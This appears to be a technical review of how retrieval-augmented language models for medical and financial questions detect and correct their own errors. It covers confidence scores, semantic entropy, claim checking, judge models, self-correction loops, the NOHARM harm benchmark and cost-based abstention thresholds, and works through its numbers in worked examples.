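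A bank or hospital most needs to know how many wrong answers a check catches for a given rate of false alarms, which neither AUROC nor calibration error measures. The right-hand column below gives a rough estimate converted from AUROC. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the check flags 10% of right answers by mistake. At that rate, flagging answers at random would catch 10% of the wrong ones.

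| Check | Model and questions | AUROC | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Qwen3.7-Plus, standard medical exam | 0.869 | 62% |
| Stated confidence | Qwen3.7-Plus, specialist medical questions | 0.614 | 19% |
| Stated confidence | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, specialist medical questions | 0.408 | 5% |
| Semantic entropy | GPT-5.4, finance and law questions | 0.507 | 10% |
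| Variation in token probabilities between answers | GPT-5.4, finance and law questions | 0.721 | 33% |
| Finer measure of disagreement | GPT-5.4, financial summaries | 0.750 | 37% |

Qwen3.7-Plus's score in the first row is weak evidence because it rests on only 11 wrong answers; the model got 94.5% of the 200 standard exam questions right. The specialist questions are a better test because the models got between 42.5% and 69.5% of them wrong. Qwen3.7-Plus did best on those, and the other four models scored between 0.41 and 0.54, so their stated confidence was of little or no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was, if anything, more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. All of these were multiple-choice questions for doctors. A patient's question about a painkiller is usually easier, but a patient is also less likely to notice a confident wrong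 answer.

Some systems use confidence earlier, to decide whether to search. She et al. advise against this unless the confidence score has been tested on the same kind of question. With an older Qwen model, searching every time raised accuracy on the specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, while the model's confidence barely helped identify which questions needed a search.

The financial results are mixed. Semantic entropy was no better than chance at detecting errors in GPT-5.4's answers to finance and law questions. In one example from Pawar and colleagues, the correct date was December 15, 2022, and the wrong answer differed only in the year. The model's token probabilities sometimes still indicate uncertainty about a date like this, which is probably why the method in the fifth row does better than the one in the fourth.

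Semantic entropy failed most completely on the financial summaries, which were synthetic texts with similar names and nearby figures. In 99% of the cases where a model made an error, the check put all of its repeated answers into one group, giving a score of zero. The answers may still have differed, because Pawar and colleagues grouped them by how similar a second program rated them, and two summaries with different figures can look very similar. A measure that kept the small differences without grouping the answers reached 0.750 on the same material, against 0.492 for the standard version. So at least some of the 99% probably comes from crude grouping, which developers can fix, but errors that the model repeats exactly are much harder to deal with.

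Pawar and colleagues also trained a classifier on both kinds of signal. Its AUROC was within 0.05 of the best method's in 20 of 26 comparisons, but it needs a set of answers from the same field that someone has already marked right or wrong. For GPT-5.4, simpler methods did as well or better on six of the seven question sets. Each set had at most 200 questions, and the leading method's margin of error always overlapped with at least one competitor's, so these rankings alone are not enough to choose a check.

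When Pawar and colleagues raised the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the checks caught substantially more errors on the finance and law questions but hardly any more in the financial summaries.

### What retrieval does to confidence

A confidence score that works without retrieval may stop working when the model receives retrieved text. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested this on 2,206 four-option medical questions. They gave nine open models either no text, a passage explaining the correct answer, or three passages from unrelated questions, and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, a variant of expected calibration error that avoids confidence ranges containing very few answers.

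The results for two of the models show the pattern most clearly.

| Text placed before the question | Qwen2.5-72B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B: calibration error | Phi-3.5: accuracy | Phi-3.5: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 4.0 points | 51.5% | 5.6 points |
| Explanation of the right answer | 90.0% | 9.4 points | 86.1% | 9.8 points |
| Three unrelated passages | 45.7% | 20.4 points | 51.8% | 33.7 points |

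With the explanation, Qwen2.5-72B was right more often than its confidence implied, which is safer than being overconfident. With unrelated passages, both models were overconfident. Phi-3.5's confidence in its wrong answers rose on average from 51% without any text to 80% with three unrelated passages. A system that withheld answers below 70% confidence would typically have stopped those wrong answers when the model had no text, but let them through once it was given the unrelated passages.

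Llama 3.1 70B behaved differently. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 21% even with the explanation, which is worse than guessing among four options. That looks like a problem with the test format, so the model's calibration scores mean little. All nine models are also old, and a passage written to explain the right answer is much more helpful than most search results.

Later work on general questions found similar overconfidence. Liu and colleagues gave small open models a correct passage, then added two that contradicted it. In two of these models, calibration error rose by about a third while average confidence hardly changed. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident. Training on about 2,000 examples, in which the model judged the passages before stating its confidence, reduced the calibration error. But this also teaches the model to rely on its own memory when passages conflict,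 which is risky for tax rules that changed after its training ended.

Agreement between repeated answers is a more accurate measure of confidence when the search succeeds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. On English questions, a model of about 7 billion parameters scored 0.127 without any passages, 0.026 when one of ten passages was helpful, and 0.192 when none was. Part of the improvement with a helpful passage probably reflects higher accuracy, since a confident answer scores well whenever it is right. The confidence score was least accurate when the search had found nothing useful, which is when someone relying on the system most needs it.

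### Checking each claim against the sources

Another approach is to split the draft into separate claims and look for a passage that supports each one, regardless of how confident the model is. If the draft includes a 20% charge on a pension withdrawal and no passage supports this, the check flags the claim. This can catch an invented rule even when the model would invent the same one ten times in a row.

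Splitting an answer into claims also works without sources. Farquhar and colleagues divided GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they wrote questions that it would answer, then tested whether new answers to those questions agreed with the claim. This method identifies the doubtful claim in an otherwise sound answer but, like ordinary semantic entropy, misses errors the model makes consistently.

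Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, moves the check forward, so that the system decides which claims may appear before it writes the answer. It works as follows:

1. Templates turn the question into a few claims to test, such as whether the evidence reports a dangerous interaction between two drugs.
2. The system compares every claim with every passage. Using shared words and tell-tale phrases, it gives each pair scores for support, for conflict, and for conditions that limit the claim.
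3. For each type of score, it keeps the highest that any passage received.
4. Rules that depend on the type of question then decide whether to state the claim, state it with conditions, report a conflict, or leave it out.

The system can therefore give a partial answer. It might state the dose and the warning from a leaflet but leave out advice on blood tests that no passage supports. This is better than withholding the whole answer over one unsupported sentence.

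When the system stated only selected candidate claims, its answers to 319 test questions contained no unsupported critical claims and kept 99.7% of the usable ones. When it stated its candidate claims without this selection, 8.8% of the critical claims were unsupported.

The zero depends on labels that Shao produced with automatic rules. Labels from a human review matched the automatic ones in only 73 of 100 cases. In 11 cases, the automatic label allowed a plain statement where the review found that the claim needed a condition. A missing condition can matter a great deal, for example if a dose is safe only for people with healthy kidneys. The system chose the right type of response (full, partial or conflicting) for 90.0% of the test questions, but guessing from the type of question alone scored 89.3%. Reading the evidence therefore contributed little to that choice, although guessing can't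 select individual claims or link them to sources.

Claim checking tests whether a draft agrees with its sources, so it can pass false claims. Like the sufficiency check, it passes an old pension age if the draft copies it accurately. Keeping the highest support score makes this worse, because one false but strongly worded passage is enough to support a claim. The system detects the error only if another passage clearly contradicts it. Claim checking can also reject true statements, such as that warfarin is an anticoagulant, if the model adds them and none of the five passages says so.

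### A second model as judge, and the problem of shared mistakes

A system can also give the question, the draft and the passages to another model, or to a copy of the same model with new instructions. This judge checks the draft for errors and returns a verdict or a list of faults. It is more flexible than the other checks. For instance, it can detect a calculation that uses the wrong year's tax allowance, or advice for adults given in response to a question about a child.

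A judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the author. In an invented example, a system writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of which are wrong, and withholds every draft the judge rejects. A judge that misses 30% of the wrong drafts lets 30 through, so the share of questions that end in a wrong answer falls from 10% to 3%. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the author might miss 80%, and the share would fall only to 8%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary errors is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on how well it catches the errors this particular author makes.

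Adding judges has the same limit. If two judges each miss 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 9%, and fewer than 1% of questions end in a wrong answer. If both miss the same 30%, the second judge only adds false alarms.

Models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, including its misconceptions and outdated rules. In a study by She and colleagues, the older Qwen model tended to give the same wrong answer each time it repeated a specialist question, so a copy of that model would be a weak judge of those answers. A judge from another developer may share fewer of the answering model's mistakes, but it still reads the same misleading passage. A more independent check would use a tool other than a language model, such as a drug-interaction database to look up warfarin and ibuprofen, or a tax calculator to recompute the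 charge. These tools cover only a narrow range of questions and their data can also be out of date, but their results don't depend on how plausible a claim sounds.

### What the answer leaves out

All these checks start from what the model wrote, which makes omissions hard to find. The ibuprofen answer that never mentions black stools can score well on confidence and pass a claim check. If all ten repeated answers leave out that warning, semantic entropy is zero. If three include it, the grouping may separate them from the other seven, but the score only shows that the answers disagree, not that the three longer ones are better.

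A judge could catch the omission if it is instructed to look for missing information, but it would need information about what a complete answer contains, which the model that wrote the draft often lacks. The system could also reverse the claim check by listing every warning in the retrieved passages and testing whether the draft includes it. That would help if the leaflet mentions black stools and the model left them out, but not if the search missed the relevant page, which often happened in Kim and colleagues' study.

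The most promising approach is probably a fixed list of required content for common, risky questions. For example, a pharmacist could specify that any answer about blood thinners must mention the signs of bleeding. Shao's templates partly do this, because they derive the claims from the question instead of from a draft. Experts need time to write such lists and can't cover every question. But the lists are probably worth writing where omissions cause most of the severe errors, as they did in Wu and colleagues' test.

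### Are the checks worth using?

The case for semantic entropy and stated confidence is mainly practical. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* argues that clinics should aim to reduce risk with several layers of protection, since they can't eliminate false answers. It recommends semantic entropy as one layer because the method needs no retraining and works with different models. Stated confidence takes even less computation. Neither method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so both can run on questions the developers didn't anticipate.

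Even a weak check catches some errors. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a check that catches a third of them with a 10% false-alarm rate flags about 33 wrong drafts and 90 correct ones, so roughly one flag in four is justified. That may be worthwhile if each flag triggers a quick second search, but not if a pharmacist has to review each one.

As models improve, a larger share of the check's warnings are false. If only 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, the same check flags about 7 of them along with 98 correct ones, so 14 of every 15 warnings are false. Staff who see that many false warnings will soon stop reading them carefully.

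The errors a check catches may also be the harmless ones, as with fallback A, and the tests by She and colleagues and Pawar and colleagues count every wrong answer equally. Showing users the score adds another risk, because someone who sees "95% confident" beside a wrong answer about their pension has less reason to ask an adviser than someone who sees no score.

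## Does checking and rewriting an answer remove harmful errors?

Checking and rewriting removes some errors but can also make a right answer wrong, and most studies report only the net result. The gains are most convincing when the check adds something the first draft lacked, such as a new search or a reviewer from another developer. There is much less evidence on whether the errors removed are the harmful ones, because almost all of these studies count every error equally.

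### How the loop works and when it stops

In most of these systems, the model writes a draft and a critic checks it for faults. The critic may be the same model with new instructions, a second model or an ordinary program. If it finds a fault, the system searches again or has the model rewrite the draft, and the critic checks the new version.

The loop ends under a stopping rule, which usually combines a pass mark with a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose the critic scores drafts from 0 to 1, the pass mark is 0.7 and the limit is three attempts. The first draft of an answer about warfarin states that ibuprofen is safe for a few days, and scores 0.4 because no passage supports this. The system searches again and finds the leaflet's warning. The second draft scores 0.9, so the loop ends.

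If the system's critic also rejects the third draft, the system could decline to answer, but many published systems deliver that draft anyway.

Whether rewriting removes harmful errors depends on how accurately the critic scores the first draft. If the critic gives a dangerous draft 0.8, the loop ends without repairing it. The system also rewrites a correct draft unnecessarily if the critic scores it too low, for example at 0.6.

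### Scoring several versions of a sentence

In an early and much-copied design, the critic is part of the model that writes the answer. For *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to produce special markers along with its text, each recording one of four judgements.

| Judgement | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Should the system search now? | Yes, no, continue |
| Is this passage relevant to the question? | Relevant, irrelevant |
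| Does the passage support the sentence? | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Is the answer useful? | A score from 5 down to 1 |

GPT-4 made between 4,000 and 20,000 example judgements of each type. A smaller critic model learned to imitate them and inserted markers into 150,000 training examples. The final model learned from these examples to predict both the text and the markers, so it can answer questions without a separate critic.

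The model works one sentence at a time. If the probability of "yes, search" is above a threshold, the system retrieves several passages and the model writes a candidate sentence from each. Every candidate then gets a score:

score = probability of the text + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The last three terms are the model's probabilities for the best value of each marker ("relevant", "fully supported" and 5). The system keeps the two highest-scoring versions of the answer so far and continues from them. Developers can change the weights without retraining the model, or make the system discard any sentence marked as unsupported.

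In this invented example, the system has found a page on doses and a leaflet with a warning.

| Candidate sentence | Text | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual ibuprofen dose | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| Warns against ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 |

The warning scores slightly higher than the dose. A cautious developer might raise the weight on support from 1 to 3, but then the dose scores higher, by 4.35 to 4.30. The dose agrees perfectly with its passage, and the support marker measures only that agreement.

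The smaller version of Self-RAG correctly judged 72.4% of the claims in a public health test. The same base model, trained on the same examples without the markers, scored 64.3% with retrieved passages. The comparison is fair and the gain in accuracy is sizeable, but Asai and colleagues did not rank the errors by severity. They also found that the smaller version was sometimes more factually precise than the larger one because it tended to write shorter answers. Shorter answers contain fewer sentences that could be wrong, but they are more likely to leave out a warning.

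Imitating Self-RAG with a prompt alone seems to work badly. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* tested a version that used a prompt in place of trained markers, on yes/no questions from finance, medicine and law. That version averaged 72.4%, compared with 76.9% for plain RAG and 80.9% for models that simply answered. The paper promotes a rival method and used only models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, so its results don't establish how well the original works. But writing a prompt is much cheaper than training a model, so many developers will be using something closer to the prompted version.

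### Searching again for missing support

Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, use the critic to decide whether the system needs another search. Their loop has four steps:

1. One search program matches words and another matches meaning. The system merges their two rankings.
2. A DeepSeek model writes an answer and a rationale made up of separate statements.
3. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another compares each statement with every passage. A statement counts as supported if the critic's confidence is above 0.5 for at least one passage.
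4. If at least 70% of the statements have support, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it adds the unsupported statements to the question and searches again.

They tested it on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of medical papers. Adding the loop to the merged search raised accuracy from 80.0% to 83.3% on MedQA and from 69.1% to 79.8% on PubMedQA. Nearly all the improvement came in the second round. A third round made no difference on PubMedQA and slightly lowered accuracy on MedQA.

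Some of the figures are hard to believe. With either search program alone, the system scored only 42–43% on MedQA, and merging the two raised this to 80%. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 74.8% on MedQA with no search (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*), so something other than search quality probably lowered the 42–43% scores. Ryan and colleagues also give a second-round accuracy of 86.1% on MedQA, which is higher than their final result, and they don't explain the difference.

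The stopping rule is weak on safety because it gives every statement equal weight. A rationale with ten statements can pass when three have no support, and one of those three could be the claim that a few days of ibuprofen are safe. If the draft fails, that claim goes into the next search, which is as risky as searching with a wrong first draft.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that their loop makes medical answers more reliable, but they measured only whether it chose the right option. They did not rank the wrong answers by severity or report how many right answers the loop changed to wrong ones.

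### A judge that had seen the answers

*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* reports that its loop raised accuracy from 53% to 86% on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about US companies' official filings. However, the system reached 86% only when its judge could see the correct answers, which aren't available in real use.

The system starts with ten passages and adds ten more after each rejection, up to 30. The instructions to the model also become more careful with each attempt. Unlike CRAG, it never searches the web, because data rules confine many financial firms to approved documents. The judge scores each draft as follows:

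score = 0.5 × numbers + 0.3 × grounding + 0.2 × completeness

The numbers term is 1 if every number in the draft appears in the passages and 0 otherwise. Grounding is the share of claims that the passages support, and completeness is the share of the question's parts that the draft answers. The pass mark is 0.5 for the first attempt, 0.4 for the second and 0.3 for the third. If all three fail, the system returns the draft with the highest score.

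Under this formula, a draft can pass on its score for numbers alone. A draft with no figures gets full marks for numbers, so the false statement that only ordinary income tax applies to an early pension withdrawal would pass at the first attempt. The pass mark also falls after each failure, and the system never declines to answer. This is an odd choice for finance, given the paper's argument that a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

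In one of the paper's own examples, the judge misses a figure from the wrong year. The question is what Apple's revenue was in 2023 and how it compared with 2022. The first draft gives $394.3 billion for 2023, and the judge rejects it because the comparison is missing. But $394.3 billion was Apple's revenue in its 2022 financial year, and the 2023 figure was $383.3 billion. Annual reports print both years side by side, so a check that only looks for the number in the passages will accept the wrong year.

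The paper doesn't make clear how accurate the system is when the judge can't see the correct answers. It reports 31%, but calls this accuracy in one place and the share of answers the judge accepted in another. Its retry counts are more useful. The judge sent back 33 of the 150 answers, and the retries corrected 12 of them. That adds at most eight percentage points to accuracy, a quarter of the headline gain. If 53% of the first drafts were right, about 70 were wrong, so the judge let through more than half of the wrong ones.

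The retries mostly completed answers that had left something out and did not improve the accuracy of exact figures. Errors in figures can be enormous. In another of the paper's examples, the model overlooked the words "in millions" and gave an amount that was a million times too small, though the judge caught the error. The paper does not grade wrong answers by severity, so an error of that size counts the same as a missing comparison.

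A retry could make the final answer worse, because the system keeps the draft that the judge scored highest, and the judge is sometimes wrong. For example, it rejected correct answers that gave "$394.3 billion" where the source had "$394,300 million". The paper claims that keeping the best draft prevents a worse final answer, but it acknowledges that an unnecessary retry may introduce new errors.

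### Reviewing without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some well-known early gains from self-correction depended on checking drafts against the correct answer. Revision stopped as soon as a draft was right, so a right answer could not be changed to a wrong one. They repeated the experiments with and without access to the correct answers. Without access, the model reviewed its own answer and decided whether to change it.

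| Model and questions | First answer | Review that stops at the correct answer | Two rounds of unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4's accuracy on 200 maths questions fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, so at least 13 right answers became wrong. The instructions probably contributed to GPT-3.5's collapse on common-sense questions, because they told the model to find problems with its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the other options usually look plausible enough for the model to switch. With more neutral instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still fell by between 0.5 and 3 percentage points after two rounds.

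Huang and colleagues also argue that researchers often compare self-correction with too weak an alternative. On maths problems, a single answer from a model was right 76.7% of the time. Having several copies of the model debate raised accuracy to 83.0% with nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers raised it to 88.2%. In a writing task, self-correction had seemed to help because the critic's instructions were clearer than the original ones. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first draft was better than the earlier corrected draft, and self-correction then made it worse.

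Neither Self-MedRAG nor the financial system was compared with an alternative that used the same amount of computing, so their gains may come from having several attempts, with the critic adding little. This is less likely for Self-MedRAG, because its second search can find evidence that no number of repeated answers would contain. Huang and colleagues recommend feedback from outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or the result of running a program.

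Those models were from 2023. Zhan, Cui and Zhang tested unaided review on medical questions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are newer but still well behind the best current models. Each model reasoned through a question, then reviewed its reasoning up to ten times, stopping once it judged the reasoning satisfactory.

| Questions | GPT-4o: before | GPT-4o: after | GPT-4o-mini: before | GPT-4o-mini: after |
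|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| HeadQA, Spanish medical exams (244) | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

With review, GPT-4o gained about 13 right answers on MedQA and lost about 11 on the other two sets, a net gain of about two in 2,017 questions. GPT-4o-mini gained about five. So review no longer lowers overall accuracy as it did for GPT-3.5, but it barely improved it here.

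The main reason seems to be that the model rarely rejects its first answer. GPT-4o accepted its first answer in more than 85% of cases on every set. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so it must have left at least about half of them unchanged. Zhan and colleagues suspect that reviewing often only produces more arguments for the first answer. This is a particular risk in medicine, where a confident explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

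### Right answers turned wrong

The net effect of a rewrite depends on two rates:

change in right answers = (wrong drafts × share corrected) − (right drafts × share spoiled)

Right drafts usually far outnumber wrong ones, so rewriting can add as many errors as it removes even if it spoils only a small share of the right drafts and corrects a much larger share of the wrong ones. If 90% of drafts are right and the system rewrites all of them, it reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong drafts it corrects is more than nine times the share of right drafts it spoils.

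A check helps by limiting rewriting to suspicious drafts. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the check flags 33 of them along with 90 right ones. If rewriting corrects a third of the flagged wrong drafts and spoils a tenth of the flagged right ones, it corrects 11 answers and spoils 9. If a better model produced only 20 wrong drafts in 1,000, the same check would flag about 7 of them along with 98 right ones, and rewriting would correct about 2 answers and spoil about 10.

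The net figure can also improve while the errors become more harmful. For example, the 11 corrected answers might have given the wrong year for a drug's approval, while one of the nine spoiled answers might now say that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. To detect this, researchers would have to report corrected and spoiled answers separately and grade both for harm. Huang and colleagues reported them separately and found that GPT-3.5 spoiled more maths answers than it corrected, but they had no reason to grade answers to school maths problems for harm.

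A developer can reduce the number of correct answers spoiled by rewriting if the system keeps the first draft unless the new search finds a passage that contradicts it. That rule would also block some good corrections, and it still fails if the new passage is false.

### Measuring potential harm directly

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, comes much closer to measuring harmful answers. It uses 100 consultations from Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, giving 1,000 variants.

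Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each possible action from 1 to 9.

| Rating of the action | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Neither | None assigned |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe |

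An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her cancer specialist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the dose, but giving other drugs first and infusing it more slowly.

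Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, they made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for the hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences between the four were not statistically significant. All systems did worse on the variants, but the clinical tools' performance dropped less than that of the general models.

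This is encouraging for retrieval, especially as Kim and colleagues had found that retrieval made medical answers slightly worse. But Wu and colleagues did not test the tools with retrieval or any self-check switched off, so we can't tell what either contributed. The tools' built-in instructions may also have helped. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models' scores but lowered the clinical tools' scores, which suggests that the tools already had good instructions for this kind of advice.

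A language model graded the answers. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor might fill those gaps, so the rates may overstate the danger to a doctor's patients. A member of the public who asks about a painkiller is much less likely to notice that something is missing.

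The percentages also don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary care, because doctors send specialists their more puzzling cases. The raters were told to consider only medical harm to the patient, so the results don't apply to tax or pensions.

### Who should do the reviewing?

Wu and colleagues also tested three ways of using models to review medical advice. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a chain, a second model revises the first one's answer. In an ensemble, several models answer independently and another combines their answers. The study used leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reviewer saw the earlier models' full inputs and outputs.

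The gains from adding reviewers depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly chosen team of models could do worse than a single model. A likely reason is that the final reviewer can delete good advice as easily as add it. A company that drafts answers with its best model and checks them with a cheaper one may get better results by swapping the two.

Teams of models from different developers did better than one developer's models reviewing their own answers. With the same final reviewer and number of models, the reviewer scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when it reviewed another model's answer than when it reviewed its own, probably because models from different developers make fewer of the same mistakes. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of developers.

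Review looks more effective in these results than in those of Huang and colleagues or Zhan and colleagues, although most of the reviewers again had no new evidence. The task may explain the difference. A reviewer can only keep or change a multiple-choice answer, but it can also add a test that the first model left out of a treatment plan, and omitted actions were the most common severe error.

The 2.6 points need careful reading, however. They are points on the severity-weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

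F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, a statistical reason rather than a clinical one. A higher score means better advice overall, but it does not show how many severe errors the reviewers removed.

### Why deleting unsupported claims is not enough

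Many self-checks work by deleting whatever the sources don't support. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, and even a perfect check of this kind would leave those in place. It could also create new omissions by deleting sound advice for which the search found no support.

This invented example uses NOHARM's weights. Suppose a good answer to the warfarin question must tell the user to avoid ibuprofen (severe if left out), to get urgent care if their stools turn black (also severe), and to ask a pharmacist for a safer painkiller (moderate). The draft leaves out only the urgent-care advice, but it also recommends a needless blood test, which is a mild error.

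| Version of the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 97% | 57% | 72% |
| Reviewer deletes the blood test | 100% | 57% | 73% |
| Reviewer also deletes the advice to see a pharmacist, because no passage mentions it | 100% | 43% | 60% |
| Reviewer keeps the draft and adds the warning about black stools | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The third version is the worst, but it would get a perfect score on a claim check. If a reviewer kept deleting claims, the answer would eventually recommend nothing.

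A reviewer therefore has to look for what is missing as well as what is wrong. The financial judge has a completeness score, but it only measures whether the draft answers every part of the question. People often don't ask about the risk that could hurt them most. Someone asking about the tax on an early pension withdrawal may never have heard of the unauthorised-payment charge, so they won't mention it. The reviewer needs to know what a pharmacist or an adviser would have raised unprompted, and a fixed list of required content is meant to provide that.

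Any sentence the system adds can be wrong, so it should make additions before the final check against the sources. During that check, it should also consider what each sentence tells the person to do. If the sources don't support a statement that a few days of ibuprofen are safe, the system should delete it. If they don't support advice to get urgent care for black stools, the system should search for that warning specifically, because wrongly removing it could do far more harm than wrongly leaving it in.

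## How sure should a system be before it answers?

The confidence a system needs depends on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. A short formula turns this comparison into a confidence threshold, but it works only if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Developers can also set the threshold using questions that experts have already marked. This gives a guarantee that holds on average across questions, but not for any one person's question.

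### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W, and declining costs D. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Answering is better than declining when this is less than D, which means:

p > 1 − D/W

Suppose a wrong answer about taking warfarin with ibuprofen does 100 units of harm, and sending the person to a pharmacist does 5 units through lost time. The system should then answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. If delay is dangerous and no pharmacy is open, declining to answer might do 40 units of harm, which would lower the threshold to 60%.

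The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the same rule works in pounds. If an adviser would check the plan for £350, the threshold for the £17,500 pension charge in Saturn's test is 98%.

The threshold should also vary with the question. A wrong year for warfarin's approval might carry a penalty of only 1, compared with 5 for declining, so the system should answer that question even when its confidence is low. Fallback A in the earlier example did the reverse, declining the history questions and answering the dangerous ones. A single threshold for every question can easily produce this result, because a model may assign lower confidence to an obscure date than to a common misconception about painkillers.

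This way of thinking is much older than chatbots. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option", which lets a recognition program decline to classify a doubtful case. *When silence is safer*, a review of research on abstention in healthcare, also treats abstention as a problem in decision theory.

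According to the review, the two main reasons to abstain are uncertainty about the answer and harm that the information itself could cause. The formula covers only uncertainty, because it assigns zero harm to a correct answer. But accurate instructions for stitching a deep cut at home could still lead to an injury. If even a correct answer would do more harm than declining, the system should decline regardless of its confidence.

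### When the confidence score is wrong

The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right, but the system has only its own estimate. Suppose it reports 96% confidence in a group of answers that are right 80% of the time. These answers pass the 95% threshold and incur an average penalty of 20 each, when declining would have incurred 5. Too little confidence also increases the penalty. If answers with a reported confidence of 90% are right 99% of the time, the system declines them and incurs a penalty of 5 each, when answering would have incurred an average of 1.

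*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a system that generated eight answers to each medical exam question and searched for evidence only if they disagreed. On the MedQA licensing questions, all eight initial answers agreed in 746 cases, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for declining, giving the unanimous answers would carry an average penalty of 13.4, nearly three times that of declining.

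Raising the threshold can't fix this if the system measures confidence by agreement, because all 746 answers already have the top score. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The models had only about 8 billion parameters, so the best current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### What a checker does to 1,000 questions

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and would give a harmful answer to 80 of them. A checker catches 70% of the harmful drafts and wrongly stops 10% of the other 920. It therefore stops 56 harmful drafts and 92 harmless ones, 148 in all. The system answers the remaining 852 questions, and 24 of those answers are harmful. The share of harmful answers falls from 8% to 2.8%.

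The checker prevents 56 harmful answers but leaves 148 people without an answer. It does more good than harm if fewer than 56 of those 148 people, or about 38%, suffer equal harm from getting no answer.

The penalties from the threshold rule lead to the same conclusion. Without the checker, 80 harmful answers at 100 each total 8,000. With it, 24 harmful answers total 2,400 and 148 declines at 5 each add 740, for a total of 3,140. If the penalty for each decline is 40, the total is 8,320, which is slightly worse than without the checker.

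The result also depends on how good the checker and the original answers are.

| | Original example | Weaker checker, catching 30% | Better model, with 20 harmful drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts stopped | 56 | 24 | 14 |
| Good drafts stopped | 92 | 92 | 98 |
| Harmful answers delivered | 24 of 852 (2.8%) | 56 of 884 (6.3%) | 6 of 888 (0.7%) |
| Share of people turned away who could suffer equal harm before the checker does net damage | 38% | 21% | 12.5% |

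The 70% catch rate is optimistic. At the same false-alarm rate, the checks on medical and financial answers discussed earlier caught an estimated 5% to 62% of wrong answers.

The 8% starting rate is lower than any *WHBench* (2026) found when it tested 22 models on women's health. *WHBench* counted an answer as harmful if it contained any unsafe recommendation or omission. By this strict definition, rates ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 47.5%. Wu and colleagues found lower rates when they counted only potentially severe errors.

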